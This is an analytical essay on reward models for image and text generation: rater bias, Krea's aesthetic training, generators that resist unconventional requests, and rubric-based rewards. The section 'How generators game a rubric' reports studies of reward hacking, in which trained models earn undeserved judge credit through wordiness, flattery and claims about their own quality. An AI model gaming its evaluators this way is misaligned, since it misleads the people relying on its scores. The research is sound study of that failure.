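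*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared raters' preferences for pictures of men and women. It used pairs with one of each, grouped by activity, such as baking or riding. In HPSv2's data, raters favoured men for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they favoured women for 11 of 18. If each activity were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as HPSv2's would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Pick-a-Pic's about half the time. This is suggestive evidence that HPSv2's raters leaned towards men, and little evidence that Pick-a-Pic's leaned either way.

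They also report a "strong preference" for White people, who account for 43% of the choices in HPSv2's data and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often White people appeared in the losing pictures. If half of all the pictures showed White people, a 43% share of the winners would mean that raters slightly disfavoured them.

### Fine-tuned generators

Abdel Magid and colleagues leave other optimisation methods to future work. In the closest available test, Cai and colleagues compared two video generators with versions that other developers had fine-tuned to raise reward scores. InstructVideo is a version of ModelScope trained on HPSv2.0, and T2V-Turbo is a version of VideoCrafter2 trained on HPSv2.1 and two other models.

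They made ten videos for each prompt and used three vision-language models to label the people in them. They measured gender with prompts that gave an ethnicity but no gender, such as "an East Asian person is baking cookies", and ethnicity with 42 prompts that referred only to "a person". The percentages below are converted from their bias scores.

| Generator | Men before | Men after | White before | White after |
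| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScope, then InstructVideo | 74.1% | 76.5% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| VideoCrafter2, then T2V-Turbo | 87.9% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

Cai and colleagues report that T2V-Turbo reduced the dominance of White people, but this finding seems to result from a calculation error. They say they subtracted one-seventh from each group's share, one-seventh being an equal share among their seven ethnic groups. With that formula, some of their published figures would imply negative shares. The shares add up to 100% only if they instead subtracted one-fifth for VideoCrafter2, where five groups appeared, and one-quarter for T2V-Turbo, where four did. On that basis the White share hardly changed, and the table uses these corrected values.

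Men became somewhat more common in both pairs. The results for race neither confirm nor contradict the audit, because White people already dominated both generators' videos and their share had little room to rise. A generator that starts with a more varied mix of people would be a better test. The labels are at least more reliable here than in the audit. Three people checked 400 videos, and their majority judgement matched the software's for 99% of the gender labels and 83% of the ethnicity labels.

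Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned a video generator themselves, using several image scores. They report that scores favouring men or women shifted the gender of the people in its videos, and that they could steer who appeared by changing the mix of people in the preference data.

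## DanceFlux and FLUX.1 Krea

Developers have trained close relatives of FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, towards very different targets. DanceFlux is *Position*'s name for a version of FLUX.1-dev trained with DanceGRPO, a method from the Chinese company ByteDance. Its reward combined a score from HPSv2.1, a later release of HPSv2 used to represent general preference, with a CLIP score for how well the image fits the prompt. FLUX.1 Krea was instead trained to match the taste of Krea, a company that runs an app for making AI images. In *A New Krea*, Perez and Rodriguez describe a team of eight people working from a living room in San Francisco. The model was released on July 31, 2025, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*.

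### The "AI look"

Krea wanted to make images that don't look AI-generated. The blog essay *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), which quotes Krea's post at length, describes the usual AI look as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on the same post, adds bland compositions and oversaturated colours.

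According to Krea, developers have concentrated on what benchmarks can test, such as whether a horse is riding an astronaut or a wine glass is full to the brim, and paid less attention to style. For style, they rely on a handful of learned scores. Krea found one of these, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, "highly biased towards depicting women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures, and bright images", although it accepts that such scores are useful for filtering out bad pictures. Taylor and colleagues' audit supports Krea's finding about women.

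Low resolution may also matter. *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a summary of Krea's post, notes that many of these scores come from versions of CLIP that take pictures at 224 × 224 pixels. Shrinking a 1,024 × 1,024 picture to that size removes about 95% of its pixels and probably most of the skin texture. That could explain why waxy skin doesn't lower a score, but not why it would raise it.

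### From a raw model to a chosen style

Krea thinks a generator should first learn from as wide a range of pictures as possible, including bad ones with accurate captions. Users often add a negative prompt, a list of things to avoid such as blur or extra fingers, and a generator can avoid only what it has learned to recognise. Later training deliberately reduces the diversity of the output to favour the pictures Krea considers right, which Krea calls "the art of mode collapse".

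Developers had already narrowed most open models in this way, so Black Forest Labs gave Krea flux-dev-raw, a model from before that stage. It made uglier pictures than finished models, but it could depict many subjects and styles and didn't have the AI look. The Decoder describes FLUX.1 Krea as based on FLUX.1-dev, but Black Forest Labs, in *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, says it supplied "a specialized and flexible base model" and that the result is compatible with FLUX.1-dev's architecture. This better fits Krea's account of starting from flux-dev-raw.

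Krea first trained the raw model on pictures its team had picked by hand, plus some made by its earlier model, Krea-1. Then it trained the model in several rounds on preference data from annotators who knew the current model's weaknesses well. Fewer than a million examples were enough, and Krea found that their quality mattered more than their number. Krea had also tried public preference datasets, but they led to unexpected behaviour, so it collected choices that matched one artistic direction. In Krea's experience, deliberately overfitting to certain styles often worked better.

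### When an average satisfies nobody

Krea gives the example of one user who loves high fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. Krea argues that if developers pool the two users' choices, the resulting preference is "not biased enough to make either party happy".

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the generator can also make a smooth, inoffensive picture that both users mildly like, and suppose the two users vote equally often on every pair. The first two columns give each user's own scores, and the last gives the single score that best fits their pooled votes.

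| Picture | Photography fan | Drawing fan | Pooled score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fashion photograph | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| minimalist drawing | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| smooth compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

The photography fan picks the compromise over the photograph only 18% of the time, but the drawing fan does so 92% of the time, so the compromise wins 55% of their combined votes against the photograph. A generator that starts with equal shares of photographs, drawings and compromises, and trains on the pooled score with a penalty weight β of 0.1, ends up making the compromise 81% of the time, even though each fan would choose their own favourite over it 82% of the time.

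The outcome depends on both users finding the compromise mildly pleasant. If they both scored it −0.5 instead, it would lose 55% of the votes, and the same training would nearly eliminate it. The conflict disappears when the prompt says "fashion photograph", provided the reward model takes the prompt into account. Krea limits its argument to taste, and thinks larger and more varied data helps with lettering, anatomy and fit to the prompt.

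Black Forest Labs reports that FLUX.1 Krea beat earlier open models in "human preference assessments" and matched its own closed model, FLUX1.1 [pro]. Such assessments measure general preference, which Krea had chosen not to aim for. If the claim is right, many people share Krea's dislike of waxy skin, and training on a better general preference score could also have produced some of the changes that Krea presents as its distinctive taste.

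### What Krea does now

In May, Krea (2026) launched Krea 2, its first model built from scratch, and complained that most generators default to something "polished, safe, and nice". *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes the model's methods and emphasizes variety more than the 2025 post did.

Lee and colleagues use quality and aesthetic scores in early training only to remove extremely poor pictures, not to train the generator on more of the high-scoring ones. They argue that deliberate blur can be scored as a fault. They also remove AI-generated pictures at this stage, because even a small proportion biased the output.

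Next, DanceFlux hand-picks small sets of pictures for separate visual domains, trains a version of the model on each, and merges the versions into one. Merging helps less in later stages because the versions' improvements begin to conflict. Krea had described much the same problem with mixing people's tastes.

The models are then trained on preference pairs, first synthetic ones and finally choices by in-house annotators. Lee and colleagues ran into a side effect of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a generator on pairs without a separate reward model. DPO trains the generator to make the chosen picture more likely relative to the rejected one. If both start at a probability of 10%, and training lowers the chosen picture to 5% and the rejected one to 1%, the ratio has improved from 1 to 5, but the generator makes the chosen picture half as often. The probability that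 both pictures lost has gone to pictures that nobody compared. Krea's models drifted in this way and developed visible artefacts, so Lee and colleagues changed the formula to limit the drift.

The last stage of Krea 2's training uses a method similar to GRPO and combines four rewards, for aesthetics, fit to the prompt, lettering, and correct structure. Lee and colleagues added the structure reward because training for looks and prompt fit alone could produce extra fingers and malformed limbs that general AI judges often missed. The aesthetic reward comes from a vision-language model that they fine-tuned on the preference data from the previous stage. Krea 2, like DanceFlux, is therefore trained to raise a learned score of how good a picture looks. But some of the preferences that Krea's score predicts come from the company's own annotators, who know what it wants.

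Krea 2 also has a prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into a long description. When Lee and colleagues trained the expander on the quality of the resulting pictures, it could settle on a "single safe, high-reward house style". To prevent this, they add a reward for variety within each group of pictures. When they tried phasing this reward out, variety collapsed quickly, so they kept it on throughout. They deny wanting to impose a house style, but they show the expander extra artistic pictures and nudge realistic requests towards photography, so Krea still helps choose the look a user gets from a short request.

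Users who want something else can supply reference pictures and set how strongly each one affects the result. Krea also offers the base model, Krea 2 Raw, for others to fine-tune.

### Asking for an unconventional picture

*Position* tests whether generators will depart from conventional beauty when a user asks them to. The researchers, from the University of British Columbia and the company Weathon Software, began with 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For each caption, they randomly chose two to four aesthetic qualities, such as lighting, colour or emotion, from a list of 12. The list came from VisionReward, a scoring system that describes a bad rating for each quality. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, used those descriptions to rewrite the caption. One rewritten prompt asks for a barely visible red double-decker bus on a dim street, in faded colours that evoke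 loneliness and anxiety.

Each generator made one picture from the plain caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Qwen3-VL then compared how well the two pictures matched the rewritten prompt, and the generator succeeded if the picture made from that prompt matched it even slightly better. This test is easy to pass, since the other picture came from a prompt that asked for nothing unusual. DanceFlux still failed about 64% of the time, which means its picture from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than its picture from the plain caption did.

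The researchers also scored both pictures with HPSv3 against the plain caption. A large drop means the second picture was less conventionally attractive, as requested. The first column below is calculated from the other two. Nano Banana is a closed model from Google.

| Generator | Ordinary picture | Unconventional picture | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
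| FLUX.1 Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| the same, trained on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux's attempts at unattractive pictures scored higher than FLUX.1 Krea's ordinary ones. A drop in score doesn't by itself prove that a model made the unattractive picture it was asked for, because a picture that left out an object named in the prompt would also lose points. The researchers therefore used BLIP to check how well the unconventional pictures matched their prompts. FLUX.1 Krea got 0.95 and DanceFlux got 0.81.

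DanceFlux's failure is a little surprising, because half of its reward was a CLIP score for following the prompt. Perhaps few of its training prompts were for ugly images. The HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores would then rarely have conflicted, and the generator could have learned to add polish to everything without lowering the CLIP score.

The PickScore result complicates the case against general preference. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore made its unconventional pictures much prettier, as measured by HPSv3. But a test on the success counts found no significant drop in its success rate (p = 0.57), whereas DanceFlux succeeded significantly less often than FLUX.1-dev. The PickScore-trained generator apparently still changed its pictures in the requested direction, but by less.

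FLUX.1 Krea did best among the FLUX models, but it started from flux-dev-raw, while DanceFlux started from FLUX.1-dev, which had probably already had some aesthetic training. *Position* acknowledges that the raw base, or light training, could explain the difference just as well as Krea's choice of target. To separate these explanations, someone could apply ByteDance's training to flux-dev-raw and run the same 300 prompts on both the raw and trained models.

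The prompts are also odder than most artists' requests, since they combine faults at random. In a conference poster for the paper, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) show eight pairs of pictures from Nano Banana and DanceFlux. Seven of the eight prompts specify blur, noise, distortion, or fragmented or warped shapes, and the other specifies only darkness and clashing colours. Failing one of those seven shows that a generator resists making damaged-looking pictures, but it is weaker evidence that the generator resists making dim or melancholy ones.

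### Can the scores recognise the right picture?

The researchers gave reward models the same kind of choice. Each model scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt and was correct if it gave the higher score to the picture Qwen3-VL had chosen. The researchers left out ties. The last column, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a model's scores separate the pairs where the unconventional picture was the right answer from those where it wasn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

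| Model | Accuracy | Area under the curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP-L | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| first Human Preference Score | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 | 0.385 |

BLIP-L and CLIP-L had no training on preference data, so the prompts were not too complicated for a small model to understand. But the accuracy column flatters most of the models. The paper also reports F1, which equals

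2c / (2c + e)

where c is the share of pairs in which a model correctly chose the unconventional picture and e is its error rate. For CLIP-L, e is 0.087 and F1 is 0.954, so c is about 0.90. The unconventional picture must therefore have been the right answer in at least about 90% of pairs. Somebody who always chose it, without looking at either picture, would have beaten PickScore.

BLIP-L's accuracy of 0.965 and F1 of 0.972 don't fit this. Together they would put c near 0.61, which is impossible on the same pairs, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. HPSv3 gave the ordinary picture the higher score in about 60% of the pairs where the other picture fitted the request better.

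Qwen3-VL both wrote the prompts and supplied the right answers, so its quirks could have influenced the results. The researchers compared its judgements with people's and got a weighted kappa of 0.80, which is strong support for them. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, so 0.80 doesn't mean they agreed on 80% of pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat chose the same picture as Qwen3-VL 85.3% of the time, with its ties counted as votes for the ordinary picture.

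The accuracy ranking of the preference scores fits the instructions given to their raters. PickScore and the first Human Preference Score, which were trained on users' own choices, are the most accurate. HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, whose instructions gave less weight to how well an image matched its prompt, are the least accurate. A score trained on such ratings should do badly when the prompt asks for something unattractive, though differences in base models and images may also contribute to the ranking.

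### Sad faces and real paintings

In another test, the researchers edited the same face to look happy, sad, angry or afraid, then checked whether a score was higher for the negative expression when the prompt asked for it.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

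When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time. This is better evidence of a bias against certain moods than the 300 prompts, because an angry face needn't be blurred or distorted. The editing could still have left small flaws in the altered faces.

Guo and colleagues also gave DanceFlux and FLUX.1 Krea the same politically critical prompts, about subjects such as war, pollution and censorship. They judged from the pictures that DanceFlux polished the criticism away while FLUX.1 Krea kept it. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture higher in all 20 pairs for which they give a count, but the scores don't show whether their judgement is right.

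Real art also scored poorly. HPSv3 gave Nano Banana's ordinary pictures an average of 12.1, with a standard deviation of 2.98. It gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, which is 2.3 standard deviations below that average, and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, which is 3.5 below. A flower study by Renoir got 8.44, about 1.2 standard deviations below, but on HPSv2 it was more than three standard deviations below Nano Banana's average.

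The researchers then scored about 10,000 real artworks from the LAPIS dataset. Some reward models rated them lower than pictures from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL-E mini.

These scores were not designed for museum paintings, and a painting has no original prompt, so its score partly depends on the text supplied with it. HPSv3 might therefore rate a generated picture in Munch's style higher than it rates the paintings. The researchers reply that generators imitate historical styles, and that training with low rewards would make them do so less, whatever the cause of the low rewards. That follows if the imitations also score low, which could be tested by asking a generator for the styles in LAPIS and scoring the results.

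### Default taste and explicit requests

Most prompts don't specify a look, so a generator needs a default. A pleasing default works well for people who type a few words and want a usable picture, and the average of many votes is a reasonable guess about what a stranger will like. *Position* accepts general preference as a default and objects only when it overrides a request.

*the rise of opinionated models* argues that only enthusiasts and professionals will learn to prompt their way around the AI look, so a developer's distinctive default style helps everyone else. It also argues that every model reflects its developers' choices, and that an openly opinionated one makes this plain. As fine-tuning gets cheaper, animation studios and others could train models to their own taste, and users could choose among them. This works better if there are many such models and their developers say clearly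 what each one favours. Krea has said what it wants to avoid, but its annotators decide how to apply that to each pair of pictures.

A chosen style can also override requests. The essay compares FLUX.1 Krea with OpenAI's image generator on descriptions of three photographs. One description asks for "shallow depth of field creating a soft bokeh effect", meaning a blurred background. OpenAI's picture had the blur, which the essay counts as part of the AI look, and the essay praises FLUX.1 Krea's picture for having no trace of that look. By the test in *Position*, a picture without the requested blur would fail.

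*Position* puts the user's instructions first because people use image generators as creative tools. Guo and colleagues argue that a generator that brightens a deliberately gloomy scene is much like an image editor that refuses to blur a photograph, which would seem absurd. They accept limits on content that harms or targets people, but don't think sadness, decay or horror belongs in that category. They think developers who suppress such pictures protect their own reputations more than they protect users. They also warn that users may come to accept the glossy default as what good pictures look like, and that these users' choices then become the preference data for the next model, though they haven't measured this.

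One objection is that the test requires technical flaws, which a good tool should avoid. The researchers reply that only one of the 12 qualities, clarity, could count as technical, and that photographers use blur to suggest motion or mood. Their reply is right about blur in general, but less convincing for prompts that require noise, warped objects and chaotic composition together.

The HPSv3 results give little support to another objection, that a generator able to make ugly pictures might make worse ordinary ones. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures scored about the same as those of FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1 Krea, and its unconventional ones scored far lower than theirs. DanceFlux scored less than two points higher than FLUX.1-dev on ordinary pictures and lost much of the ability to make unconventional ones. The researchers also made a small add-on that helped FLUX.1-dev produce some of the unconventional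 pictures, and they want developers to let users adjust the strength of aesthetic training or switch it off.

All of these positions assume that a generator should match somebody's taste, whether the public's, the developer's or the user's. According to *Position*, Helliwell questioned that assumption in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* (2024). She argued that in aesthetics we may not want AI fully aligned with human values, and supported a moderate version of alignment proposed by Peterson. Art history offers some support for her view, since critics and the public at first rejected Expressionism and abstract art, and a reward model trained on their votes would probably have given both low scores. But people have also rejected a lot of art that nobody later came to admire, so a low score is not a sign of merit. A generator that follows the user's request doesn't have to predict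 which unpopular pictures will turn out to be good, but this leaves open what it should do when the user wants to see something they would never have thought to ask for.

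## Written rubrics as rewards

A reward model trained on votes has to work out what people valued from the pictures they chose. A rubric is a written list of criteria, so its author decides in advance what should count. An AI judge, usually a general language or vision-language model, checks each output against the criteria, and the results add up to a reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula as

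reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where s₁ is the judge's score for the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight. In a pass-or-fail rubric, each s is 1 or 0. Developers often divide the sum by the total weight, so that a perfect output gets 1.

### One brief, two rankings

Suppose a publisher needs a cover for a ghost story. In the brief, the publisher asks for a flooded library at night, in a melancholy mood, with empty space at the top for the title. Image A is well drawn but cheerful. Image B is melancholy, but some of its shelves are warped.

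| Criterion | Weight | Image A | Image B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| shows a flooded library at night | 3 | yes | yes |
| leaves space for the title | 2 | yes | yes |
| has no visible drawing errors | 3 | yes | no |
| has a melancholy mood | 2 | no | yes |

Image A gets 8 points out of 10 and image B gets 7, so A wins. If the publisher raises the weight for mood from 2 to 4, A gets 8 out of 12 and B gets 9, so B wins, although neither image has changed. Suppose a generator starts out making images like A and B equally often, and is trained on points divided by the maximum, with a penalty weight β of 0.1. It ends up making images like A 73% of the time under the first weights and 30% under the second.

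Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that very different sets of verdicts can earn the same total. With the original weights, a well-drawn, melancholy picture of a dry library would get 7 points, the same as image B. They also distinguish a criterion's importance from how well it separates the outputs being compared. Both images leave space for the title, so that criterion can't separate them in training, whatever its weight. Their method infers an output's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. It assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which is doubtful for a brief in which mood and good drawing are separate goals.

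### Questions written by developers

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), whose lead author had also led the work on ImageReward, breaks the quality of a picture down into 61 yes-or-no questions. The questions fall into five groups: fit to the prompt, composition, quality, fidelity, and safety and emotion. Most come from ordered scales. Colour brightness, for example, runs from "bright" through "ordinary" to "dark", which becomes the questions "Are the colors bright?" and "Are the colors not dark?" A picture gets two yeses if it is bright, one if it is ordinary and none if it is dark. The researchers also put asymmetry, emptiness and negative emotion at the bad end of their scales, which is why *Position* could use the scales' descriptions to write its unconventional prompts.

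Annotators from a specialist company answered the questions for 48,000 pictures. Their instructions gave more than ten examples for each judgement, and their answers were 89% consistent. The researchers then trained a vision-language model to give the same answers.

Xu and colleagues derived the weights from other people's choices. They took 44,000 pairs of pictures from the HPSv2 and ImageReward data and fitted the weights that best predicted which picture people preferred. This amounts to a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of answers. The table shows the gap in points between the top and bottom of some scales. The last column converts this gap into the predicted chance that people prefer a picture at the top of the scale to one at the bottom, if both get the same answers to every other question.

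| Top and bottom of the scale | Gap | Chance that people prefer the top |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fits the prompt / doesn't | 2.354 | 91% |
| very rich / empty | 0.894 | 71% |
| very clear / completely blurry | 0.216 | 55% |
| symmetrical / asymmetrical | 0.171 | 54% |
| bright / dark | 0.153 | 54% |
| very positive / very negative emotion | 0.051 | 51% |

This score penalizes dark pictures only slightly, but training a generator on it amplifies the effect. With β = 0.1, a generator that starts by making equal numbers of bright and dark pictures ends up making 82% bright ones. The penalty for emptiness is nearly six times the penalty for darkness, so the score works against the person Krea describes who loves minimalist drawings.

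The preference data could set the size of a weight but not its sign. Whenever a question got a negative weight, the researchers set that weight to zero and refitted the rest. They did this because the answers overlap, so a feature people like can get a negative weight by accident. But the rule also means that no set of votes, however one-sided, could have made the score favour dark or asymmetrical pictures.

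The overlap also makes the weights harder to interpret. Both questions about avoiding negative emotion have a weight of zero, even though avoiding negative emotion correlates more strongly with people's preferences (0.18) than bright colours do (0.10). Other questions, perhaps those about brightness and richness, probably account for the effect, so a sad picture can still lose points on those questions.

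When Xu and colleagues used the score to train SDXL, they added a rule that gives small weights a lot of influence. They made eight pictures for each of about 63,000 prompts and kept only pairs in which one picture scored at least as high as the other in every group of questions. Safety and emotion are one group. Evoking a "very positive" response has a published weight of only 0.051, but if two pictures are equally safe and only one evokes that response, the other can never be the winner, even if it fits the prompt far better.

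Spelling out the criteria reduced accuracy only slightly on HPSv2's test pairs, where the score predicted people's choices 81.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2 itself. On a new set of pairs, the score was more accurate than HPSv2, at 59.5% compared with 55.6%.

### Criteria written by experts

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 as a benchmark for medical answers from chat models. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the part of the benchmark's data in which physicians applied 34 shared criteria to models' answers. That part contains 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two for each case.

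The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged a criterion met 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" that often at random would disagree 35% of the time. Their kappa, or agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about 0.36.

Differences in how strictly physicians grade account for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Differences between criteria account for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case. Physicians had more than twice the odds of disagreeing when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest writing clearer test cases, although missing context explains only about 3% of the variation.

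These figures measure how consistently experts apply criteria, not whether they would write the same ones. They also come from using HealthBench as a test. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, likewise use it to evaluate models they had trained with other rubrics. HealthBench is therefore good evidence about expert criteria used for held-out evaluation, but not about what happens when a generator trains on them.

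### Criteria written by a model

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* leaves the writing to a vision-language model:

1. For each pair of pictures with a known winner, the model writes five candidate rubrics that explain the choice.

2. A second call to a model checks whether each rubric leads back to the same winner. If it doesn't, the model gets up to five attempts to revise it. About 87% pass at once, and fewer than 4% end up in the bin.

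3. A model merges the survivors into one rubric, which then stays the same for every prompt.

4. During training, the generator makes two pictures for a prompt and the judge picks the better one according to the rubric. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −0.1. Ties are not allowed.

The check in step 2 catches explanations that point to the wrong picture, but not plausible explanations that had nothing to do with the choice. If someone picked a picture for its mood and it also had sharper textures, a criterion about textures would pass.

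As few as 100 pairs are enough to produce a rubric. The pairs come from ShareGPT-4o-Image, which the paper describes as about 92,000 samples made with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper doesn't make clear who chose the winner in each pair. The published text-to-image rubric has ten themes, including architecture, lighting, texture, anatomy and signs of AI generation. Some of it matches Krea's taste, such as the warnings against over-smooth surfaces. But it also counts "surreal details" among the signs of AI generation, so a judge following it could mark down a melting clock that an illustrator wanted.

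None of the ten themes covers how well an image fits the prompt, although the judge receives the prompt. Training FLUX.1-dev this way still raised its scores on three tests of prompt following. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the judge in the table.

| Training | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.66 | 83.84 | 71.09 |
| judge without a rubric | 0.77 | 85.02 | 75.69 |
| judge with the rubric | 0.80 | 85.76 | 76.85 |

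Between 61% and 80% of each gain in these runs appeared without any rubric, so most of the improvement came from the judge's own unwritten standards. This counts against the paper's conclusion that the main obstacle to good rewards is the lack of explicit criteria.

Human input made a larger difference when the researchers tested how well Gemini predicted people's choices. On HPSv3's test pairs, Gemini's own rubric raised its accuracy from 76.6% to 78.3%. When the researchers also gave it examples that people had selected, with reasons for each preference, accuracy rose to 90.8%.

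*Auto-Rubric as Reward* rates its risk of reward hacking as low, partly because the judge doesn't change during training. HPSv3 didn't change during training either, and FLUX.1-dev still learned to raise its HPSv3 score while getting worse at following prompts. A fixed judge prevents one kind of instability, but its mistakes also stay the same, so the generator can learn to exploit them.

### Rubrics for writing

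Rubrics appeal to developers of language models because most writing has no answer that a program can check. Two 2025 papers, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, by Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, and *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed training on them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model writes the criteria from a question and a reference answer, and sorts them into essential, important and optional points and common pitfalls. The model's instructions describe optional criteria as "Nice-to-have style or extra depth". Treating style as optional is sensible for a question about drug doses, but style may be the main thing readers care about in a short story, which also has no reference answer to take the essential points from.

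*Writer-R1* (2026) makes rubrics specifically for open-ended writing. Its judge gives each item a whole-number score up to a stated maximum, and the reward is the total score divided by the sum of the maxima. An item worth up to 20 points therefore counts twice as much as one worth up to 10. If the scoring fails altogether, the text gets a reward of 0.4. This keeps training going, but a generator whose stories deserve 0.2 would get a higher reward by learning to write something the judge can't process.

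Another approach is to train a model to write rubrics based on expert choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Agreement was lowest for reports on the arts, with a kappa of 0.35, compared with 0.50 for law and regulation. A rubric learned from the arts pairs is therefore based on a less settled standard.

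The learned rubrics predicted the experts' preferences on held-out pairs with 66% accuracy. The paper treats the experts' 71% agreement with each other as a practical upper limit, but the formula used earlier for ImageReward's annotators gives a limit between 71% and 83% for predicting one expert's choice. The rubrics may therefore have more room to improve than the paper suggests.

### How generators game a rubric

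A generator can learn to exploit an AI judge's biases, just as it can exploit the errors of a trained reward model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists wordiness, flattery and self-certification (claims in a text about its own high quality) as features that can earn a text undeserved points.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this develops. They trained a small language model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the judge had begun to credit since the last check. They counted a credit as wrong only if three leading models from different companies all rejected it.

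| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training, the model trained with the weak judge was therefore mostly learning to get credit for things it hadn't done. This hurt the medical model's HealthBench score, which peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

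The mistakes fall into three kinds. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. On the library brief, this would mean crediting a dry library at night. In 35%, the judge credited something that wasn't in the answer, which would be like marking a cheerful picture as melancholy because the brief mentioned a ghost story. In the other 29%, it accepted something related, such as a bookshop instead of a library. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. Rubric writers can avoid some mistakes of the first kind by splitting "flooded library at night" into three criteria.

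A better judge doesn't help with faults that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues report that even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, leading models preferred its answers when grading with the rubric but the original model's answers when grading without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in the training data had a positive weight, so there were no penalties, and adding another claim could earn points, usually without risking any. The graders without a rubric were also AI models with their own preferences, so human readers would provide a stronger test.

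*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make gaming harder by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step. To detect gaming, it scores the same answers with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A training judge that always scores too high by the same amount produces a constant gap, so the warning sign is a widening gap. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training. Repairing the rubric first is the more promising way to deal with missing criteria, since dropping criteria at random can't add new ones.

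### What a reader can inspect

Written rubrics make a reward model's criteria easier to inspect and change. Anyone can see from VisionReward's published list that an "empty" picture loses points, and can argue that it shouldn't. By contrast, Guo and colleagues had to run hundreds of prompts through HPSv3 to find out what it scored low. A user who objects to a criterion in a rubric can also delete it or change its weight without collecting new votes.

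A published rubric doesn't always show how much each criterion counts. The judge in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* considers all the themes together and gives one verdict, so nobody can tell how much texture counted against composition. It gives a written reason, but the order of the pictures also affects its choices. With the rubric, Gemini agreed with people 92.2% of the time with the pictures in their original order and 64.4% when the researchers swapped them. This means that for at least 27.8% of pairs, it chose the same position both times, whichever picture was there.

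The wording of a criterion also doesn't show how well the judge applies it. One question in VisionReward's rubric is whether the hands in a picture are "essentially correct". On test pictures, the judge matched the annotators' answer only 26% of the time, much less often than a coin toss would. The question has a weight of zero, so these errors don't affect the reward.

Large general models also apply the same rubric differently. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) gave several models the same medical answers and rubrics. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians' scores 68% of the time, about as often as physicians agreed with each other, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 agreed only 28% to 30% of the time. Claude did best on other tasks. A developer who swaps one judge model for another can therefore change the reward without editing the rubric.

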